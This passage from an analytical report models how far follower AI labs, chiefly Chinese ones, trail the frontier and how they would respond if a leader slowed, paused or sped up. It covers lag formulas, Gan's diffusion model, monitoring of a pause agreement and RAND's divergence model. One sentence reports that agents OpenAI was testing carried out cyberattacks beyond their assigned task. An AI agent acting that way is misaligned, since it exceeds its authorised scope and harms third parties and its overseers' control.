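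The assumption that costs start to fall at once probably makes following look easier than it is. A follower must choose its methods before training, so a model it releases today uses knowledge that is already some months old. If that delay is three months, the lag in the base case rises from 6.3 to 8.2 months. But costs may fall fastest just after a capability first appears, which would shorten the lag.

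Followers also differ in skill. Mertens and colleagues found that developer-specific technology changes the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of up to 61. They concluded that methods may spread more slowly than people often assume. A follower that needs three times as much compute as the formula assumes would lag by 9.3 months, the same as one with a thirtieth of the leader's compute. DeepSeek has a reputation for efficiency, so its lag may be shorter than the formula predicts from its compute ratio.

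### Three reasons for a faster frontier

The frontier might speed up because compute grows faster for everyone. If log g doubles, so that both sides multiply their compute by 25 a year instead of 5, the lag falls from 6.3 to 4.6 months. The leader reaches each new level sooner, and the follower, whose compute also grows faster, reaches it after a shorter delay. This case is the closest to Kokotajlo's wind.

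Followers might also learn more from a better frontier. If log r doubles as well, the catch-up rate r rises to 256 a year and the lag falls to 3.2 months. That rate is above the range MIRI considered likely for the year ahead (2 to 200). A rise to 57, the higher of MIRI's two historical estimates, would give a lag of 3.8 months. At such short lags, the time it takes to train and release a model may matter more than anything in the formula.

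Finally, the leader might speed up alone. Suppose its compute grows 25-fold a year while the follower's still grows 5-fold. The compute ratio then rises from 10 to 50 after one year and to 250 after two. The formula still works if D is the current ratio and g is the leader's growth rate, because the lag is how long ago the leader had the level that the follower can now reach. The lag is 7.8 months after one year and 11.1 months after two, and it keeps growing by 3.2 months a year.

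For the first 6.3 months, however, the lag doesn't change, because the follower is still matching models that the leader built before it accelerated, and those are no harder to match than before. The lag begins to lengthen when the follower reaches the first model built after the acceleration. Anyone tracking only the lag would miss the acceleration until then.

The fixed-budget developer in Fogelson and colleagues' model is a more extreme example of this. It moves along the leader's path at 55% of the leader's speed, so its lag grows by 5.4 months every year (own arithmetic). It still eventually reaches every level that the leader has reached.

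### What happens to the capability gap

The log-linear relation that Ho and colleagues used gives a second way to derive the lag. If both sides have equally good software, the capability gap is k × ln D, so a tenfold compute ratio produces a gap of about 9 points on the ECI, however fast the frontier moves. The lag is the gap divided by the frontier's pace. A 9-point gap is therefore a lag of 13.5 months at 8 points a year, the rate before April 2024, and 7.2 months at the later rate of 15 points a year.

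The lag formula gives the same result. When only software makes a capability cheaper, and both sides have that software, r measures the software progress they share. The pace of the frontier is then k × (ln g + ln r), and dividing k × ln D by that pace cancels k.

The two results differ when followers have compute savings of their own. Ho and colleagues estimate that better software reduces the compute needed at the frontier about 6-fold a year, well below the catch-up rate of 16 in the base case. For the models with the best software at each date, whether or not they were the most capable overall, they estimate a reduction of about 9-fold a year. Larger savings among followers than leaders would produce this difference, but it may be noise because the ranges are so wide (1 to 50 for the first estimate and 3 to 40 for the second).

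The table compares the cases on both measures, assuming that software progress at the frontier cuts the compute needed for a given capability 6-fold a year. The frontier moves at about 13 points a year in the base case and about 20 when the leader's compute grows 25-fold a year. The faster compute growth doubles only the part of the pace that comes from compute, so the overall pace less than doubles.

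| Case | Yearly growth in compute | Catch-up rate | Lag | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower growth for both | 2.2-fold | 16 | 7.7 months | 6.5 points |
| Base case | 5-fold | 16 | 6.3 months | 7 points |
| Faster growth for both | 25-fold | 16 | 4.6 months | 7.5 points |
| Faster growth for both, faster catch-up | 25-fold | 256 | 3.2 months | 5 points |
| Faster growth for the leader alone, after one year | Leader 25-fold, follower 5-fold | 16 | 7.8 months | 13 points |
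| Faster growth for the leader alone, after two years | Leader 25-fold, follower 5-fold | 16 | 11.1 months | 18 points |

When compute grows faster for both sides, the follower's lag falls by more than a quarter, but the gap rises slightly. This is because the savings specific to followers, such as those from distillation, close less of the gap when raw compute drives more of the progress. A follower could truthfully announce that it had cut its lag from six months to under five, even though its customers found the best American models further ahead than before.

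The gap also shows sooner than the lag that a follower is falling behind. When the leader speeds up alone, the gap grows from 7 to 10 points in the first six months, while the lag stays the same. GLM-5.2, which yaroslavvb placed only 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index when the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60. The 3.4-month lag was measured against an older model, so it could not yet reflect how long Z.ai would need to reach Fable 5.

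### If ideas spread at their own speed

The formula assumes that the catch-up rate stays the same however far behind a follower is. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, makes a different assumption. In this model the follower advances through its own research, at a speed a, and through diffusion from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining capability gap each month, so a follower that is further behind learns more. If the leader moves at a constant speed v and diffusion closes the share d, the gap settles at

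gap = (v − a) / d

At that point the follower moves as fast as the leader. A wider gap would give it more to copy and speed it up, and a narrower one would slow it down. If the leader speeds up but the follower's own research doesn't, the gap widens. Dividing the gap by the leader's speed gives the lag, (1 − a/v) / d (own arithmetic).

To put numbers on this, Gan takes a lead of four to eight months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which also assumes that the follower would need about a year to catch a leader that stopped. With a six-month lead and constant speeds, diffusion then accounts for 80% of the follower's progress and closes 13% of the gap each month (the second figure is own arithmetic). The results for a faster leader are quite unlike those of the formula:

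| Change | Capability gap | Lag in Gan's model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 6 months |
| Leader twice as fast, follower's own research unchanged | 2.25 times as large | 6.8 months |
| Both the leader and the follower's own research twice as fast | 2 times as large | 6 months |

These figures are also this report's own calculations, and they apply after the gap has settled. The lag in this model never exceeds 7.5 months, however fast the leader goes, because a wider gap always gives the follower more to copy. But in the formula, the lag can grow without limit if only the leader accelerates.

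Neither assumption is fully convincing. Gan's diffusion term requires no compute, but a follower can't absorb unlimited amounts of a leader's progress without compute to make use of it. The formula goes too far in the other direction. A follower far behind has more published methods to choose from and stronger models to learn from, so its costs could well fall faster than those of a follower close to the frontier. Gan points out that the large share attributed to diffusion is an output of the model and that nobody has measured it directly.

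The two approaches also disagree about what happens when research speeds up for everyone. In the formula, the lag shrinks and the gap hardly changes. In Gan's model, the gap doubles and the lag stays the same, because most of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, which closes a fixed share of the gap each month. The disagreement is about how fast ideas spread. In 2019, Kokotajlo expected that leaks and spying would not speed up along with research. If he was right, followers will get less help from a faster frontier than his wind analogy suggests.

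Some channels clearly do speed up with the frontier, as MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model showed. Others depend on people reading papers, changing jobs and repeating experiments, and there is no obvious reason these should take half as long when AI models improve twice as fast. The lag therefore probably shrinks modestly when everyone speeds up together, by an amount between what the two models predict.

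### A smaller share of a larger bill

A follower's lag can shrink without any fall in the compute it needs. To stay six months behind, a follower has to match what the leader could do six months ago. That takes the compute the leader used then, divided by the factor by which the requirement has fallen since. At a catch-up rate of 16-fold a year, that factor is 4 after six months.

Suppose the leader starts with 1 unit of compute. In the base case, it has 2.24 units after six months and 5 after a year. The follower needs a quarter of the six-month figure, or 0.56, which is about a ninth of the leader's compute at the end of the year. If the leader's compute instead grows 25-fold over the year, it reaches 5 after six months, so the follower needs 1.25. That is a twentieth of the leader's year-end total of 25, but more than twice what the follower needs in the base case.

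| Case | Share of the leader's compute needed to stay six months behind | Compute needed after one year | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower growth (2.2-fold) | 1/6 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| Base case (5-fold) | 1/9 | 0.56 | 2.8 |
| Faster growth (25-fold) | 1/20 | 1.25 | 31 |
| Faster growth, catch-up rate of 256 | 1/80 | 0.31 | 7.8 |

With faster growth, the follower needs less than half the share it needed before, but after two years its bill is eleven times as high. A catch-up rate of 256 makes following cheaper during the first year, but by the end of the second the follower still pays almost three times as much as in the base case.

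Cheaper chips reduce these numbers only a little. If the same money buys 1.4 times as much computation each year, as Gundlach and colleagues assumed, a follower must raise its spending 3.6-fold a year to grow its compute 5-fold, and 18-fold a year to grow it 25-fold. No company could keep that up for long, though a leader with large revenues and willing investors could probably do so for longer than a follower. A speed-up that starts with everyone may therefore continue only for the leader as followers run out of money. A follower that starts with a tenth of the leader's compute and can manage only 5-fold growth has 0.5 times the leader's starting compute after one year and 2.5 times after two, when it would need 1.25 and 31 times.

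Such a follower can accept a longer lag instead of dropping out. In the base case, each extra month of lag reduces the compute it needs by 31%, and when compute grows 25-fold the reduction is 39%. A company whose customers don't need the best model might reasonably decide to stay nine or ten months behind instead of six. So a faster frontier gives followers a stronger reason to wait, even where it would let a well-funded follower come closer.

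All of this covers only the final training run, but followers also pay for experiments and for serving their models. The total cost rises by the same factors as in the table if experiments grow in step with the largest runs, and by less if followers can copy more of their methods from a faster leader.

### Comparing the formula with measured lags

Published estimates of the United States' computing power range from 10 to 16 times China's. For that range, the formula predicts a lag of 6.3 to 7.6 months, which at first sight fits Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

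This agreement is weaker evidence for the formula than it seems, because the catch-up rate is so uncertain. Epoch's 80% interval for the rate runs from 2 to 50 a year. With a tenfold compute ratio and 5-fold growth, a rate of 2 gives a lag of 12 months and a rate of 50 gives 5 months, so nearly any lag measured so far would have fitted. The formula also can't be used to infer the causes of a lag, because different values of D and r can give the same one. The lag is six months with D = 5 and r = 5, with D = 10 and r = 20, or with D = 16 and r = 51.

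National totals are a poor guide to single models. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese lag has ranged from 4 to 14 months since 2023. With g and r fixed, the compute ratio would have to vary between about 4 and 170 for the formula to produce that range. More likely, most of the variation comes from release timing, and a smaller part comes from changes in the frontier's pace or in how fast methods spread.

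Comparing pairs of models tests one part of the formula more directly. Epoch AI gives a speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5. At a catch-up rate of 16, the compute needed to match it would have fallen to 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by late April 2026, when DeepSeek released V4 Pro. CAISI judged V4 Pro about equal to GPT-5, and Epoch estimates its training compute at 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the prediction. The same method is less accurate for o1 and the updated R1. It predicts that R1 would have needed 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost three times Epoch's estimate of 4 × 10²⁴. An error of that size is about what one should expect when the leader's compute is a guess.

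The relation between the gap, the pace and the lag is easier to check. Epoch AI measured an 8-point gap for open-weight models in early 2026, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. At a pace of 15 points a year, that gap should correspond to a lag of 6.4 months, but Epoch's headline figure for the same period is four months.

The difference comes mostly from how Epoch decides that a model has caught up. It recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and it counts an open model as level with a closed one if the open model wins in at least 5% of the resamples. This test is lenient, since a model that is probably somewhat worse still passes. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rises to six months, close to what the gap implies. Lags measured with the lenient test will be shorter than the formula predicts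 even if the formula is right.

### What the speed-up of 2024 can show

The best test would be to measure the lag in the same way before and after a change in the pace of the frontier. The acceleration of April 2024 looks like such a test. Ho and colleagues found that the pace rose by a factor of 1.95, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold for an acceleration. In trials on simulated data, their method could detect a real doubling within two or three months, but it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of the trials without one. The acceleration is probably real, since METR's time horizons show a similar change in the same year, but its exact date and size are less certain.

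The cases above support the earlier conclusion that followers sped up too. If the leader alone grew faster for two years, the gap would be 18 points and the lag 11 months, both well above what Epoch and most others have measured.

The data can't show how much followers sped up when the frontier did. If the gap in points depends only on the compute ratio, the lag should have roughly halved after April 2024. In Gan's model, the lag should have stayed about the same while the gap in points doubled. AISI reported that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed over the two years to December 2025, which favours the compute-ratio formula. But Epoch AI measured an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and four months for early 2026. The first period includes 15 months before the acceleration and 18 after it, so its average can't show whether the lag changed when the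 frontier sped up.

The assumption that leaders' and followers' compute grows equally fast is just as hard to check. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train V3 in December 2024 and 9.7 × 10²⁴ to train V4 Pro. That is growth of a little over twofold a year (own arithmetic), compared with fivefold in the base case. If the leaders' compute had grown fivefold a year over the same period, DeepSeek's lag should have lengthened by about two months a year.

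But the leaders' training runs may not have grown that fast either. OpenAI used an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and about three times as much for GPT-5 nearly two and a half years later, which is growth of only 1.6-fold a year, although xAI used far more for Grok 4. So the compute ratio may have stayed fairly steady because both sides grew slowly, while improvements in post-training and reasoning accounted for more of the progress than the base case assumes. If compute grew 2.2-fold a year on both sides, the lag would be 7.7 months instead of 6.3. Epoch's table has no compute estimates for most of the leading closed models since GPT-5, so nobody outside the companies knows the current ratio.

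The lags measured in late 2026 are longer than the four months that Epoch AI measured on its general index in the spring, but they come from narrower tests and may not mean that the overall lag is growing. The lag on cyber tasks was 6 to 7 months, and in September Epoch found open-weight models about 7 months behind on a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture. The furniture test also shows that a lag in months reveals little about the gap in ability when a skill improves quickly. Scores on it rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. If they rose at a steady rate, a seven-month lag would have been worth about 36 percentage points (own arithmetic).

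## What happens when the leader slows or stops

No AI leader has yet stopped for long enough to show how its followers would respond. The question became practical in the summer of 2026, when over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), the letter asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing AI development. The usual objection to slowing down is that China would catch up or take the lead. These are separate risks, because a follower can catch up largely by copying the leader, but copying alone can't put it ahead.

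### Matching a leader and passing it

A follower loses most of the savings from following once it catches up, because there is no leader left to copy. To advance further, it has only its own research and whatever compute it can add.

If the leader slows or stops, a follower might still advance at a fair speed. If the next gains need only larger training runs, the follower can scale up the recipe it has copied without any new ideas. Ho and colleagues estimated a slope at which ten times the compute adds about 9 points on the ECI. DeepSeek's training compute has grown a little over twofold a year, which would add about 3 points a year, a fifth of the frontier's recent pace of 15. At fivefold growth, scaling alone would add about 6 points a year, or two fifths of that pace (own arithmetic). Any better methods the follower found would add to these gains. These figures assume that the recipe keeps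 working at larger scale and that the follower can get the chips.

### How long a stopped leader stays ahead

In the diffusion model of Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University,

follower's speed = a + d × G

where a is the speed of the follower's own research, G the capability gap and d the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. When the leader stops, the gap shrinks and leaves less to copy, so the follower slows down as it gets closer. At the moment it draws level, only a remains.

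The catch-up time depends on how quickly the follower slows. Let u be d × G / a, the ratio of diffusion to own research on the day the leader stops. The follower's speed on that day is a × (1 + u). From then on the gap shrinks at the follower's speed, and every point that disappears from the gap takes d off that speed. The speed therefore decays exponentially at the rate d. The follower draws level after T months, when its speed has fallen to a:

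a × (1 + u) × e^(−dT) = a

Solving for T gives

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / d

Until the leader stopped, the follower was keeping pace, so its lag was G / (a + d × G). Dividing the catch-up time by the lag leaves only u:

catch-up time ÷ lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

This ratio is close to 1 for a follower that copies almost nothing, and it rises as the follower copies more. We can calculate u from the lag and the catch-up time, and the share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion is u / (1 + u). Gan calculates both for a catch-up time of 12 months and lags of 4, 6 and 8 months.

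| Lag | Progress that comes from diffusion | Share of the gap that diffusion closes each month | Speed below which the leader loses its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 94% | 24% | 6% of its old speed |
| 6 months | 80% | 13% | 20% of its old speed |
| 8 months | 58% | 7% | 42% of its old speed |

The last two columns and the next table are this report's own calculations. The next table shows what happens in the six-month case after the leader stops. It gives the remaining gap as the time the leader took to cover that distance.

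| Months since the leader stopped | Follower's speed compared with before | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 6 months of progress |
| 3 | 67% | 3.5 months |
| 6 | 45% | 1.9 months |
| 9 | 30% | 0.7 months |
| 12 | 20% | none |

The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first half of the year and the rest in the second half. Someone who extended the trend of the first three months would expect the follower to catch up after about seven months, almost five months too early.

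All of this depends on the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need 12 months to catch up if the United States halted. The group expects catching up to take longer than the current lag because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms, but it shows no calculation, so the 12-month figure is a judgment. ChinaTalk similarly estimates that the Chinese lag would roughly double if Chinese developers couldn't follow closely behind American ones.

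Gan's 80% therefore isn't evidence that catching up would take a year, because Gan fitted the model to that year. If a follower's own research supplied half of its progress instead of a fifth, a six-month lag would take only 8.3 months to close (own arithmetic). The lag formula from the previous section gives an even shorter time, 6.3 months, because it assumes that the cost of matching the leader keeps falling at the same rate until the follower catches up.

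### A leader that keeps moving, but more slowly

If the leader slows to some steady speed v, the gap and the lag settle according to the same formulas that the previous section used for a faster leader:

gap = (v − a) / d

lag = (1 − a/v) / d

The table applies them to a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, once the gap has settled. All the calculations are this report's own.

| Leader's new speed | Capability gap compared with before | Lag | Catch-up time if the leader then stopped |
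|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the old speed | 2.25 times | 6.8 months | 17 months |
| Unchanged | the same | 6 months | 12 months |
| Half | 0.37 times | 4.5 months | 6.8 months |
| A quarter | 0.06 times | 1.4 months | 1.6 months |

If a leader halves its speed, its lead eventually shrinks by only a quarter when measured in months, but by almost two thirds when measured in capability. The leader also has much less time to stop later before followers catch up. These changes are gradual, and the gap takes about five months to move halfway to its new level.

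If v is smaller than a, the formula gives a negative gap, so the follower overtakes. In this example, the leader has to keep at least a fifth of its old speed to avoid being overtaken. At a tenth, the follower would overtake it after about 16 months (own arithmetic). The threshold is the part of the follower's progress that comes from its own research, so it is as uncertain as the 12-month estimate.

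In Gan's fuller version of the model, where compute grows and better AI models speed up research, the leader could cut the share of its compute that it spends on capability research from 50% to about 0.86% and still keep its lead. At equal capability, the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the leader needs only 0.13 squared, or less than 2%, of its usual research compute to match the follower's speed. With a research share of 0.5%, it would lose the lead after about 20 months. Few governments would want to run close to this limit, because the leader would have almost no time to react if the follower did better than expected.

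It also matters whether a leader slows steadily or stops and restarts. Suppose a leader would normally reach a dangerous level of capability in one year but wants to take two. If it runs at half speed throughout, it keeps its lead and arrives with the follower 4.8 months behind. If it stops for a year and then returns to full speed, the follower catches up in the middle of the two years but is again 4.8 months behind when the leader arrives, and the capability gap is twice as large (own arithmetic). The follower ends up further back because it had less and less to copy during the year the leader stopped.

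Researchers also disagree about when to slow. The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on the risk that each company may run, because it would slow development most in the late stages, when models are most dangerous. A fixed limit on research compute would mostly slow the earlier stages. Gan's simulations suggest that a late slowdown could backfire if China doesn't join it, since the follower could catch up just as both countries' models become most dangerous. In the simulations, a full-speed race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. A risk cap on the leader alone raises this to 97%, whereas a rule that gives 5% of compute to capability research and 25% to safety lowers it to 41%. These percentages build on the AI Futures Project's illustrative figure of 75% for a full-speed American programme, so only the direction of the changes is informative, and even that holds only if a racing follower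 can narrow the gap in the final stage.

### A pause on both sides

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but the catch-up time still falls because both keep installing chips. A follower that secretly restarted after two years would have far more compute to close the same gap. In Gan's calibration, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

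In the calibration, compute doubles every six months and research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the follower's own research could run twice as fast after one year and four times as fast after two. Putting those higher values of a into the simple formula gives catch-up times of 8.2 and 5.1 months (own arithmetic), close to the fuller model's results. If the agreement also limited new chips, the catch-up time would fall more slowly.

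This makes cheating harder to respond to as the pause goes on. An inspection system that takes ten months to discover a secret programme would be good enough at the start, when the other side has twelve months to respond, but too slow a year later.

Gan turns this into a condition for an agreement that both governments would accept and keep. In the worked example, each government gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other side doesn't respond in time. Monitoring produces evidence of cheating at an average rate of m findings a month, and the other side has a window of w months in which a finding is still useful. Cheating doesn't pay if

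m ≥ ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)) / w = 0.383 / w

Neither government will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. At the assumed cost of 27 per unit of m, this limits m to 0.056, or about one finding every 18 months. The two governments would therefore agree to pay for enough monitoring only while the follower needs at least 6.9 months to catch up, which is the case until month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could never start.

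Gan says there is no evidence to guide the choice of the main values behind these payoffs, so the dates are only illustrations. Even with deterrence in this sense, a secret advance would still have about a 68% chance of escaping detection in time at the minimum level of monitoring. Governments hold back only because the gamble isn't worth it on average.

The shrinking window is still a problem for longer pauses. Plan A, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, has the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, including a five-year pause once AI reaches the level of top human experts. A critic objected in an online discussion that researchers might meanwhile find a much more efficient learning algorithm that runs on modest hardware. A defender replied that the plan includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress. If those efforts failed,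 a secret programme could catch up sooner than the growth in chips alone implies.

A leader overtaken during a pause can still finish first, however. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader, but a leader that restarts on schedule after three years still reaches the last milestone first, in month 39.6. The follower advances slowly once it is in front because it has nothing left to copy. Its temporary lead would therefore decide the contest only if it could use that lead before the leader came back.

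A rival with as much compute as the leader would catch up sooner, because it doesn't depend on diffusion. If it were six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months. This case fits two large American companies better than it fits the United States and China. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who writes that American companies feel locked into a race with each other and only to a lesser extent with China. The shorter catch-up time between them may be one reason they feel this way.

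### Whether China would slow down too

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* gives his two main reasons: AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, and agents that OpenAI was testing had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task, in an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. He proposes that companies first admit permanent outside evaluators, developers in democratic countries then agree on limits, and governments finally seek a global arrangement.

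*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) describes a proposal that does not include a halt. The proposal assumes that the American lead over China limits how far democratic countries can slow by themselves, so it calls for the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to prevent the theft and unauthorised distillation of American models.

In Gan's model, chip controls would lengthen the catch-up time by reducing the follower's own research, and measures against theft and distillation would lengthen it by reducing diffusion. With a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, a 10% cut in either adds about 0.6 months. Halving diffusion raises the catch-up time only to 14.9 months, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises it only to 13.5. So if the leader stopped completely, these restrictions would not secure the second of Amodei's two years.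 A slowdown to half speed is much easier to sustain. In the example above, it gave the leader an extra year while keeping it ahead.

President Trump rejected the idea of slowing, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Leavy (2026) agreed with him in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The Chinese government doesn't seem to see the plan that way. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry attacked Amodei's essay, which also asks Washington to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips remotely in foreign data centres. The two governments are reacting to different parts of the plan. A slower American frontier would let China narrow the gap, while the chip controls would hold it back, and Amodei wants the controls to offset the slowdown.

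The Substack essay *America First* questions the warning that China would overtake a slower America, because people who give it often also say that Chinese developers depend on American models. If they do, slowing the American companies might slow everyone, even without a treaty. The AI Futures Project uses the same argument to support slowing down alone, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Lawfare describes the reverse effect, in which a leader that accelerates often makes its competitors speed up too.

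Lawfare's main example also shows the limit of this argument, because a copied method can take a follower past the leader if the follower's own research is good enough. Google published the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. *America First* notes that Chinese developers have pioneered techniques that American companies now use, and it calls its own argument speculation. It proposes measuring how much each non-American release depends on the public capabilities of American models. Gan had to infer roughly this share from the 12-month estimate, and measuring it directly would do more to settle the dispute than any further modelling.

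The two sides disagree less than they appear to. In Gan's model, a follower such as China at first keeps its old speed when the leader slows, then loses speed as the gap closes until it moves exactly as fast as the leader. China would overtake only if its own research were faster than the slowed American frontier. With a six-month lag, a leader at half speed is safe from being overtaken unless the 12-month estimate is badly wrong. At a quarter speed, the leader is barely safe, and with an eight-month lag it would be overtaken.

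China might also choose to slow down. The AI Futures Project thinks China could follow an American example because it also wants AI development to be safe. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who argues similarly that when one company stops, it becomes easier for others to stop. But a leader can't rely on its rivals slowing down when it decides how much of its lead to give up.

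### The view that compute decides

Other writers think copying matters much less than chips. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), Scott Alexander estimates that the US has ten times as much computing power as China, which he says gives it a lead of one to two years. He argues that methods spread quickly between the two countries, so the American lead in compute becomes a lead in models. Anthropic likewise calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier AI. In Senate testimony presenting the company's position, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap.

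If compute were all that mattered, a leader that stopped would stay ahead for longer than the AI Futures Project thinks. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would need 17 months to catch up if its compute grew fivefold a year, and almost three years if it grew at DeepSeek's recent rate (own arithmetic). But the compute needed to match an existing capability also falls over time, which is the most likely reason the measured lags are well below Alexander's figure of one to two years.

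His argument about safety rules is stronger. He considers laws that require companies to publish safety policies, test for dangerous capabilities and report what they find. People at AI companies told him that such rules might add about 1% to the cost of training, and he adds another 1% for later requirements such as outside audits. A tenfold advantage would then become 9.8-fold, which in the lag formula shortens the lead by less than two days (own arithmetic). Selling China advanced chips could reduce the advantage to about twofold, according to estimates he cites from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. In the same formula, the lead would fall from 6.3 months to 1.9. These figures support modest regulation, but Amodei is asking for a change in the frontier's pace, which could reduce the advantage by far more than 2%.

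Alexander also doubts that China is trying to build better models than the United States. He describes a "fast follow" strategy in which China accepts a lag of a year or two and aims to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the lead is supposed to cover, how large it has to be and how long it has to last. Gaining or losing a few months at the frontier matters little if applications decide the contest, and a slower leader could use the time for deployment, but those months could be decisive if winning depends on reaching some threshold of capability first.

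Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself. He thinks an unregulated race would lead to the worst outcomes, but he points out that Anthropic is ahead in that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, suggests that the West could slow down without losing its lead because China is too far behind. That would be safer to assume if the lead were in compute than if it depended partly on secrets, which a rival can steal at any time. The AI Futures Project says that American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign governments. Racing ahead might therefore give China the strongest systems almost at once, while slowing down and improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead in the end.

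The group's fallback is that the United States could speed up again if China came close to taking the lead. The United States would have to notice China's progress and restart its own research within the catch-up time. After a long period at half speed, the catch-up time is just under seven months in the six-month case. Much of that time could pass before anyone outside China knew about the progress, because a Chinese developer can use a strong model internally for months before releasing it.

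## When frontier models speed up their owners' research

A company that keeps a strong model in-house can use it to build the next one. If the model speeds up research, the leader gets a better model sooner and speeds up again, while its followers work with weaker ones. Companies with more chips can also run more copies of their best model. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that these gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing, and expected them to become so within a few years. The capability gap could then widen even if the compute ratio stayed the same.

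### When a lead widens by itself

Faster research at the frontier doesn't automatically lengthen a follower's lag. A follower that reaches some level six months after the leader can then use its model for research just as the leader did. With equally many chips, it would stay six months behind, like the second car in Kokotajlo's example. The lag grows only if the follower passes a level more slowly than the leader did:

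leader's research speed at that level > follower's own research speed at that level + diffusion

In Gan's six-month case, the follower matches the leader's speed, with 20% coming from its own research and 80% from diffusion. If a new generation of models doubles the research speed of any company that has one, the follower's own research will run at 40% of the leader's old speed once it has built such a model. If diffusion stays at 80%, the follower will move at 120% of that old speed, compared with 200% for the leader at the same stage. It will need ten months to cover what the leader covered in six, so the lag will grow from six months to ten (own arithmetic). To keep the lag at six months, diffusion would have to double too, as it eventually does in Gan's model.

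The capability gap can also start to widen by itself. Suppose each extra point of capability raises research speed by a fraction e, the leader gains v points a month, and diffusion closes a share d of the gap each month. Each point of gap then adds e × v points a month to the leader's advantage in speed, while diffusion lets the follower recover d points a month. The gap settles if e × v is smaller than d, but grows faster as it widens if e × v is larger.

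If the frontier advances 15 ECI points a year and d is Gan's 13% a month, each ECI point would have to raise research speed by about 11% for the gap to grow without limit. If the frontier moved twice as fast and diffusion did not speed up, a little over 5% would be enough (own arithmetic).

### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) includes this kind of feedback in a model of two competing economic blocs, set in a future where AI can replace human labour in any task. A bloc has a decisive economic advantage if its early lead sets off feedback that keeps widening the income gap, so that the follower can't restore the balance within any relevant period.

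The model tracks the logarithm of the ratio between leader and follower in technology quality (x), in deployment, meaning how much AI labour the economy uses (z), in hardware (h) and in income (y). The leader starts with an advantage that lasts 3 to 24 months. After it fades, the gaps change each year as follows:

change in x = λx × x + β × z

change in z = ρ × x + λz × z − τ × (z − h)

change in h = μ × y + λh × h

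A negative λ means a gap tends to close, for example because the follower imitates the leader. β measures how much a bloc improves its technology by using it, ρ how much deployment increases when technology improves, and μ how much investment in hardware speeds up when income rises. The term with τ applies only when hardware is too scarce for the deployment the leader wants. In that case, h also replaces z in the top equation, because a bloc learns only from the AI it runs. Income depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital, which can adjust quickly or slowly.

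The blocs can diverge in three ways:

- If λx is positive, better AI speeds up the leader's research by more than diffusion gives back. The technology gap then grows by itself, and the blocs diverge whatever the other values are. λx has the same role as e × v − d above.
- If λx is negative and hardware is plentiful, they diverge when β × ρ > λx × λz. Use improves the technology and better technology brings more use, faster than the two gaps close. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel.
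- If λx is negative, hardware is scarce and capital adjusts quickly, they diverge when β × μ > λx × (λh + μ). The leader spends its extra income on hardware, which lets it deploy and learn more and so earn more.

One of Sytsma's examples, the "stable gap", shows how scarce hardware can hold a leader back. It sets all three λ values to −0.15, β to 0.2, ρ to 0.4 and μ to 0.05. With plentiful hardware the blocs would diverge, because β × ρ (0.08) exceeds λx × λz (0.0225). With scarce hardware they converge, because β × μ (0.01) is below the threshold of 0.015. If hardware investment responded twice as strongly to income, they would diverge even with scarce hardware (own arithmetic). When hardware is plentiful, slow capital can delay divergence but not prevent it.

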